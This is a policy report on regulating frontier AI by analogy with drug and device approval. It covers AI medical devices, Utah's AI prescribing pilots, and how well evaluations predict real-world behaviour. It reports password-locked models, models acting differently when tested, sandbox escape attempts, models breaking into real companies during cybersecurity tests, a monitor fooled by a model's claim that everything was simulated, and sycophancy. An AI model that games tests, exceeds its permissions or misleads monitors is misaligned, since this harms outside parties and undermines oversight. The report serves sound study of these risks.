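Drug trials take place in clinics, with patients, doctors and outside statisticians, whereas an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. Carpenter and Ezell describe how this could mislead a regulator, who might see only some tests, see the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that a developer exists.

Close supervision also takes many people. The United States had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send their regulators hundreds of measurements every quarter. Even in medicine, companies often fail to run the follow-up studies they promised. One study of drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

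A company may also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that an AI developer could do something similar by "password-locking" a model, so that it appears less capable unless the prompt contains a secret password. A model might also learn in training to behave well when tested, even if nobody intended it. To make cheating harder, *Certified Safe* would give the regulator full access to the model, let it repeat a secret selection of the developer's tests, and have it build up its own private tests. It would also protect whistleblowers, since an employee finally told regulators about Volkswagen's software.

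Large training runs are easier to detect because they need enormous data centres. The 2023 executive order required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in about 12 days. A cluster one-tenth as large, which companies did not have to report, would take almost four months, or nearly ten months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A developer could also split the work between several cloud providers. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and describes secret training as one of the easier problems to solve.

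### Use inside the company

Unlike an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf, an unreleased model can do harm, because someone could steal it or the company could use it internally. Developers use their own models to write software and do research, so a company might gain a great deal from a powerful model before applying to sell it. A rule that covers only sales would not apply during this period.

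Drug companies need permission at an earlier stage, before they test a drug in people. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar rule for AI, requiring approval before training starts. The regulator could then insist on good security from the beginning, but a company could still copy a finished model and use it in secret. *Certified Safe* rates this as one of the hardest problems to solve and relies partly on whistleblowers. Companies would be most tempted to secretly use their most capable models, which could help them build the next one.

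A national regulator would also have limited power over foreign developers. A dangerous drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, but a dangerous model released in one country could help attackers anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines. They see some encouragement in the history of European drug regulation, which was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the stricter standard over time.

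A regulator's threat to refuse future products might be more effective in AI than in medicine. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. An AI developer that releases a new model every six months would need the regulator's approval 20 times in ten years. But the threat would not deter a company that expected a single secret model to put it permanently ahead.

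### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Inspectors could not recover every copy of an open-weight model the way the FDA recovered all 234 remaining gallons of the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) would require hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to restrict or remove harmful models. This would make the models harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.

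Approving an open-weight model is therefore close to irreversible. In the earlier ten-year drug example, approving early was worth far less than waiting if withdrawal had no effect. A regulator could reasonably allow a developer to offer a model on its own servers but refuse, on the same evidence, to let it publish the weights.

The tests would also have to be tougher. *Certified Safe* recommends that testers draw out a model's abilities with whatever methods its users will have. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, so the regulator would need to know what the model can do without them. A developer could release a model in stages, first on its own servers and later as a download, but months of safe use with the safeguards in place would be weak evidence that the model is safe without them.

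The benefit of refusing approval also depends on what else people can download. If a foreign developer will publish an equally capable model in six months, an American refusal delays the danger by at most six months. The delay could still be worthwhile if it gives software companies time to fix the flaws the model can exploit.

### A general model has no stated use

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the use on its label, but a frontier model can have many uses, such as helping a student revise, a programmer find a bug or a criminal write a convincing fraudulent email. According to the AI Now Institute, makers of general-purpose systems seldom make specific claims about benefits that a regulator could test. Nearly every use of a frontier model would therefore be what the FDA calls off-label.

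The same ability often produces both the benefit and the harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owners repair them or help attackers exploit them. A trial of the model alone cannot measure whether it does more good than harm, because that depends on who uses it and how quickly the owners respond.

For this reason, the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's methods suit specific applications better than the general models underneath them. A regulator could require the maker of a tool that screens job applicants to show that it picks good candidates and treats groups fairly. For general models, AI Now suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the main checkpoint at the general model, because a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. It would add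 another for high-risk applications.

Whether it is better to check the general model or its applications depends on the harm. Unfairness in hiring arises in a particular application, and a test of the general model could easily miss it. Dangerous biological knowledge is in the general model, and a user could get at it through a homework helper as easily as through a laboratory tool. A government worried about both harms would need to check both the model and its applications, which is expensive.

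*Certified Safe* would have the regulator judge only safety, which avoids the problem of measuring benefit. This simplifies the regulator's task, but a model that could speed up medical research would have to meet the same standard as one that offers no new benefit.

### Models are replaced before the evidence arrives

Confirming a drug's benefit or discovering a late harm can take four years, but the evidence is still useful because a drug can stay on sale for decades. If a model is in use for only a year, evidence that takes four years to gather arrives three years after people have stopped using it.

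Some evidence about AI arrives much faster, though. If people use a model ten million times a day and it makes a dangerous mistake once in a million uses, it will make about ten on the first day, although somebody still has to notice them. A regulator could therefore set a confirmation period of weeks or months for mistakes with immediate effects.

Slower harms, such as workers losing skills or users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, might take years to appear and involve several successive models. Researchers would therefore have to follow users rather than a single model. Their findings about older models would help a regulator judge a new one only if it behaved similarly.

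Short product lives also leave less time for the review itself. *Certified Safe* proposes saving some time by having the regulator and developer plan the final tests while the model is still training. But it assumes that each developer produces a new generation every one to two years, and leading developers now release new models within months of their previous ones. At that pace, it would be hard to keep setting up a separate review board and negotiating requirements for every model.

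*Certified Safe* also argues that certificates would not need regular renewal because models become obsolete quickly. This is less convincing for a model that businesses build into their products and use for years. Yearly renewal, as in Europe's conditional drug approvals, would be a safer starting point for a model approved on incomplete evidence. A developer that was late with its studies could then lose the approval by default.

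### Three proposed designs

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed design. It borrows some ideas from the FDA but draws mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would take each model through these steps:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the amount is above the threshold, it applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model, its training data, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also predicts how well the model will score on tests at set points during training.
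2. The developer tests the model at those points. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the agency can demand tighter security or pause the training.
3. While training continues, the agency draws up a certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet before release. The developer plans tests to show that it meets each one.
4. The developer runs the tests and submits the results. The agency checks them and repeats some of the tests itself.
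5. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card that states where and under what conditions the developer may offer the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
6. After release, the developer reports harmful incidents and retests the model periodically. The agency inspects the company, and it can impose fines or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The weakest part of the plan is the certification basis. For aircraft, the requirements are exact. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing, and a twin-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Engineers can write such rules because they understand how aircraft fail. *Certified Safe* says that the requirements for AI should be specific,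 testable and complete, but it does not supply them. It rates both writing them and proving that a model meets them as deep problems that need much more research.

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation by noting that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. It was written in 2024, before a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The figure also leaves out the 346 people killed in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. *Certified Safe* recounts that Boeing had obtained an exemption from one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. So even a mature certification process with well-understood tests can fail when a company withholds information.

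The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and modelled its proposal on the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the riskiest category. It accepts that nobody yet knows what standards a general model should meet. Its approval checkpoint would start with lighter requirements and a strong duty to disclose information, then become stricter as the regulator learned. Independent auditors would test the model, and developers might first have to run a small supervised trial or release it only to vetted researchers.

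The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It regards approval before sale as the point at which a regulator has most power, because the company cannot earn anything until it complies. It is pessimistic about relying on action afterwards, since the FDA's own power drops sharply once a drug is on the market. This table compares what the three would require:

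| Design | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Permission to train, tests during training, proof that the model meets every listed requirement | Limits on deployment, repeat tests, incident reports, inspections |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Notice of large training runs, independent audits, possibly a supervised trial, approval of the general model | Reports of incidents and near misses, a complaints ombudsman, a duty to restrict or retire harmful models |
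| AI Now Institute | Documentation of general models, evidence of safety and benefit for applications | Active monitoring, incident reports, penalties large enough to affect the biggest companies |

The two institutes disagree about industry fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks mandatory fees from developers would help make a regulator independent and well funded. As a guide to the cost, it cites Britain's aviation regulator, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The AI Now Institute warns that companies gain influence over the FDA by paying for its reviews, because the agency must regularly account to them for its budget. Routing a levy through the national treasury would reduce this influence, but the legislature could then cut the regulator's budget.

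None of these designs can easily reproduce the help the FDA gets from groups such as the hospitals and insurers that limited the use of Aduhelm. The AI Now Institute notes that few comparable groups stand between an AI developer and the public. AI systems also often affect people other than the buyer. An employer that likes its screening software has little reason to ask whether it wrongly rejects applicants, and the applicants may not know the software exists.

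### Whether there is time to build it

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined four ways of regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubt that governments have the technical knowledge and institutions to make any of them work as intended. An earlier summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023) explains the objections to licensing. A government would need months or years to establish a dedicated agency, rules about who needs a licence, and standards for tests before release. Licensing could also hold back useful safety research by smaller groups and leave the market to a few rich companies.

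The objection about competition is strong, because Carpenter's model of drug approval also predicts an advantage for companies the regulator already knows. *Certified Safe* considers the problem minor, since only companies that spend enormous sums on training would need approval. That answer works only while the computing threshold exempts smaller developers from approval, and *Certified Safe* doubts that the threshold will last.

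The objection about time is weaker, because it is a reason to start early as well as a reason not to expect quick results. A government that had begun writing test standards in 2023 would now have three years' experience.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug approval took most of a century to develop. Regulators began with weak powers and became stricter as pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials improved. Governments could likewise begin AI regulation with registration, incident reports and shared testing methods, and use what they learn to decide whether approval is practical.

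Some newer proposals would move faster. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* argues that AI companies can already detect growing risks in their own systems but cannot act on them alone, so compliance with safety rules should be mandatory. It proposes tightening the rules as models become more capable. The sandbox trial that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles proposed in 2026 is closer to conditional approval.

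How gradually a government can tighten regulation depends on how bad the first disaster is likely to be. Congress was able to strengthen drug law after each disaster, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from. If so, a country could not count on learning from the first disaster. Strict rules might then be justified before the tests are good enough to support them, even though regulators would refuse some safe models.

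## AI medical products already regulated by this combination

The FDA has been authorising AI medical devices since 1995. Under US law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A program that transcribes a doctor's notes usually falls outside this definition, but the FDA may regulate it if it also suggests a diagnosis, as Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025). Most AI devices do one narrow job, such as marking possible tumours on a scan, and about three-quarters are for radiology.

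### Clearance by resemblance

Device law is more lenient than drug law. A drug company must show in controlled trials that its product works, but the maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route, called 510(k) clearance, often requires no clinical trial. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a separate review, in which the FDA sets special controls for that type. Only the riskiest devices need strong clinical evidence, under a route that device law calls premarket approval.

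On 4 September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. When the list had 1,247 devices, the FDA had cleared 1,195 of them (96%) through the 510(k) pathway, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

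Small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons. If each new product finds 1% fewer tumours than the one before and still passes as equivalent, after ten steps the newest product finds almost 10% fewer than the original.

Outsiders often can't tell how well an AI medical device performed in tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for all AI devices cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Most summaries did not describe the design of any study, and only 6.1% reported safety risks. When a summary described a study, the researchers had usually analysed existing records rather than followed new patients. The FDA sees more data than it publishes, but a hospital choosing between products may have only the summaries.

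### Approving changes in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a range of future updates along with the original device. The agency introduced these plans in 2019, and Congress put them into the same 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval. In each plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

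Suppose a company sells software that marks possible lung nodules on adults' CT scans. The company expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the software every three months on images from new scanner models. It must then test each new version on a fixed set of 2,000 scans. The company may release a version only if that version finds at least 94% of the nodules and raises no more false alarms than before.

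An update that passes this test needs no further review. But changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and the conditions and patients it is meant for. The company would need a new FDA review to have the software estimate whether a nodule is cancerous, however accurate the estimates are, or to update it for children's scans.

### What the adverse-event reports leave out

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of these reports for AI devices. It was meant to cover about 950 devices approved from 2010 to 2023. The final dataset had 823 devices cleared through 510(k) and 943 reports: 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

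Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper says that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but its table gives 82% for the four most-reported product categories. By either figure, the FDA had received very few reports about most AI devices. The makers of the two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the high counts do not show that the products were dangerous.

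No report gave the location of the event, which matters because AI software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date was missing from 32% of reports and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. As with drug reports, there were no usage figures for calculating failure rates.

The categories were also unreliable. Neither of the two deaths appeared to be related to the glucose meter. One of the injuries followed a heart scan analysis that missed a patient's disease because of a human analyst's mistake. The only two reports on a heart-monitoring system were classed as malfunctions, although in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts.

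Better forms could fix some of this, but they would not reveal failures that appear only across many patients. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The software is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because any one patient with an 80% chance of disease could still be healthy. Similarly, doctors who see one patient at a time may not notice that software makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, or that it has become less accurate as the hospital's patients have changed.

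For these reasons, Babic and colleagues judged the system insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. They suggested that makers report quarterly on a device's performance in different patient groups and on significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which people use it.

### Recalls

By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those whose records did not make clear whether there had been a study.

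Clinical studies may not explain this difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, and physical products have more parts that can break. After adjusting for such characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

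The reports also seem to miss many problems. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study, 22 had no matching report in either the FDA's database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. The search relied on company and product names, so it may have missed some reports.

In the cohort of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.8% were later recalled, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through 510(k). This may be because AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to notice, and recall rates alone are not enough to tell which.

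### The FDA on generative AI and monitoring in use

*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that repeatedly checking how a product performs where people use it should be central to developing medical AI. It also calls for special methods for evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The FDA has limited means to carry out such checks. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency can order a company to collect data on a device already on sale, but that it has called this authority limited and said it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. By September 2025, the agency had nearly 15% fewer staff than in 2023. The paper proposes repeating some devices' original tests at intervals, which would lengthen if the results stayed stable. Hospitals would pool summaries of the results in a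 shared registry. Since participation would be voluntary, companies with poor results would have the least reason to join.

In November 2024 the FDA's digital health advisory committee discussed generative AI. Some members compared assessing a language model to assessing a doctor, with standardised tests followed by supervised practice. The committee wanted makers to disclose each model's training data and error rates. Members recognised that a company building a medical product on another developer's model might not be able to get this information.

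As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. An outside count could miss one, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* does not yet identify devices that contain language models, though the agency intends to do so in a future update.

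### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has moved faster than the FDA by letting two companies use AI to prescribe medicines. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Each waiver lasts 12 months and states that it is not an approval or endorsement of the product.

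The first company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions around the start of 2026. The 192 medicines it can renew include blood thinners and antidepressants but no controlled substances. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. The AI then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) loosens supervision in stages. For the first 250 patients, physicians review renewals before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review renewals afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

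In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The company says that its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient had an adverse event. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns because two physicians had disagreed with the AI. That is 2.2% if they reviewed 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state.

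Critics writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that Doctronic's AI can see a patient's laboratory results or doctor's notes. Some medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests, and a patient may not remember her results or know that they matter. They also found that the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration.

The second scheme, from Nolla Health, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. Utah authorised it in October 2026 to treat acne with a short list of creams and other skin treatments, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office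 of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm.

The rule of three shows what a clean record at each stage could rule out:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Harm rate still possible if none is harmed | 1.2% | 3% |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
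| Harm rate still possible if none is harmed so far | 0.24% | 0.6% |

If Nolla's AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of its first 500 patients. It would seriously harm about 100 of the next 100,000.

Even these limits are optimistic. A physician can stop a bad prescription for any of the first 100 patients, so an absence of injuries among them is weak evidence that the AI is safe without that check. How often the physician had to change the AI's decision would be more informative. Only the next 400 patients test what happens without prior approval, and if none of them is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.75%. A reviewer also can't tell from a prescription whether the patient had a bad reaction three weeks later, so someone has to follow up with the patients.

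A harm rate of 0.6% may be tolerable if the harm is irritated skin, but not if it is internal bleeding from a blood thinner. Doctronic's list therefore requires much stronger evidence. If its first 1,250 patients were spread evenly across all 192 medicines, reviewers would see six or seven patients for each. Nonalgorithmic describes the review stages as separate for each group of medicines, which would provide more evidence. In the last stage, a physician who checks 5% of renewals will see, on average, only one in 20 mistakes.

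Utah can withdraw a product more easily than the FDA can. The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas the FDA took four years to remove the drug Makena from the market after its confirmatory trial failed.

### From narrow products to general models

These products show that a regulator can approve software that keeps changing if the regulator can specify in advance what each new version must do. A lung scan either contains a nodule or does not, so a fixed set of scans is a fair test of an update. But retraining a general model to write better software may also change how the model answers questions about medicine or weapons. A change control plan for such a model could specify tests for known dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, but could not list every ability that an update might affect.

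Supervised practice is also easier to arrange for a narrow product. Nolla's physicians can recognise a poor acne prescription, and the short list of treatments limits the harm it can do. Few people could check a general model's work across all its uses.

Reporting for frontier AI is likely to have the same weaknesses. Device makers have a legal duty to report, and trained staff use many of their products, yet the FDA receives almost no reports about most AI devices. Reports about a general-purpose model would come from a much wider public, who may not know that a model was involved in their injury.

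The device studies offer little guidance on deliberate misuse, because a radiologist has no reason to trick nodule software into giving a wrong answer. The 1,614 authorisations also do not cover everything people use for medical advice. Since the FDA's authority depends on what the maker says a product is for, a developer can sell a general chatbot without medical claims and avoid device review, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

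## What testing before release and monitoring after release reveal about frontier models

Developers rely mainly on evaluations to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough to release. These evaluations work like surrogate endpoints in drug trials. A model's refusal of 500 test requests for help with a weapon matters only if it predicts how the model will behave after release.

### What a valid surrogate must predict

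In medicine, a surrogate can track the outcome closely and still fail to show whether a treatment works. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must both predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Few surrogates meet this standard, so researchers usually apply a looser test, checking across many trials whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most.

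Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. A large American trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate outcome, but more than doubled the death rate. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

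An evaluation could fail in the same way. If a developer trains a model until its safety score improves, the model may have become safer, or may have learned to do well on that kind of test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell which has happened. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Validating an evaluation the way medical researchers validate a surrogate endpoint would require the scores of many models and the rate at which each caused harm in use. Developers publish many scores but few rates of harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that building evaluations that accurately represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

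Anthropic's results from 2026 show how much results can differ between two tests of similar conduct. In one simulation, the models were given a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software. In the other, the models had ordinary programming jobs, and Anthropic counted attempts to break out of the sandbox, their closed working environment.

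| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero, though eight models are too few to measure it precisely and Anthropic has reservations about the exact order. A regulator that relied on the sandbox test would have rated Mythos 5.1 the safest of the eight, but the model ranked third from the bottom in the hacking exercise.

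AI evaluations are also used for a harder task than the surrogate endpoints in accelerated approval, because they stand in for safety. The FDA uses surrogates to judge a drug's benefit, but still judges safety largely from the side effects that trial patients had. When a surrogate misleads, a confirmatory trial can reveal the mistake, as it did with bevacizumab for breast cancer. Developers don't have to run an equivalent study after releasing a model, so a mistaken safety score may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

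### One correct answer and sixteen

Many published scores measure how often a model succeeds on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

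The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%. On that measure, a single wrong answer among a group's 24 runs cuts the group's score from 100% to 33%, because only a third of the possible selections of four runs from six leave out the wrong one.

Even so, the best models were more consistent than expected from their single-try scores. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular questions, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A tester who asks one of these questions will probably see the failure quickly, but a user who needs the answer gains little by asking again.

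The number of tries matters even more for dangerous requests, because people can keep asking. If a model refuses such a request 97% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 16 times has a 39% chance of getting an answer, and someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance. A 97% refusal rate on single tries would therefore offer little protection, even though it would look reassuring in a report.

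*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency within a test, not the gap between testing and use. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were designing the exam, so the models' failure rates on the exam do not apply to ordinary questions. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right.

### Faults found after release

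In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after its evaluations had generally looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints, including that the model supported delusions.

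OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users. The users' approval was a poor surrogate for usefulness, since people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It uses the same ratings in such trials, so the training raised one of the measures by which OpenAI would later judge the update.

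In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI traced the problem to an update that was active for 16 hours. The update changed software around the model, not the model itself, so repeating evaluations of the model alone would not have caught the fault.

A third problem took much longer to surface. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of short exchanges would not detect this decline.

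| Problem | Release | Recognised | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April and took about a day |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Faulty update stopped 8 July |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | Acknowledged August 2025 | OpenAI reported improvements in October 2025 |

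For the affected medicines in the 2017 cohort, the median time to a first safety action was 4.2 years. The first two AI problems became known within three days because they were easy to see and the product had a huge number of users. The third was not publicly acknowledged for 15 months, though OpenAI may have known about it earlier.

These times are not strictly comparable with the figure for medicines. The drug studies measured the time until the FDA acted on a risk to patients, whereas OpenAI and xAI reacted to bad behaviour without establishing how many people it had harmed. Three well-known cases also cannot show the typical delay, and the delay cannot be measured for harms that nobody has noticed yet.

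### When the test does the damage

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April.

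In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
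- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords and keys from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before anyone knew. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

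The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer who read 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of finding none.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. Its researchers had restarted the model from points in the original run, with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

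Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had compared two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had been trained on exercises that rewarded respecting limits. The evaluations showed only a small difference, within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, so Anthropic released that one. After further experiments, the company is reasonably confident that this was a mistake.

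Monitoring could fail too. Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. It missed so many actions because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. Novo Nordisk's staff made a similar mistake when they rejected a report of a stroke because the customer thought the drug had not caused it.

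Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need an internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Drug trials can also injure people, but the FDA can stop a trial before it starts, and the volunteers have agreed to take part, unlike the companies that Claude attacked. A government that required more testing of dangerous abilities would therefore need safety rules for the tests.

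### An outside check on a developer's safety claim

Anthropic also publishes arguments that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October.

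In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

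This kind of agreement does not last long. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, that argument for safety is weaker for each more capable successor.

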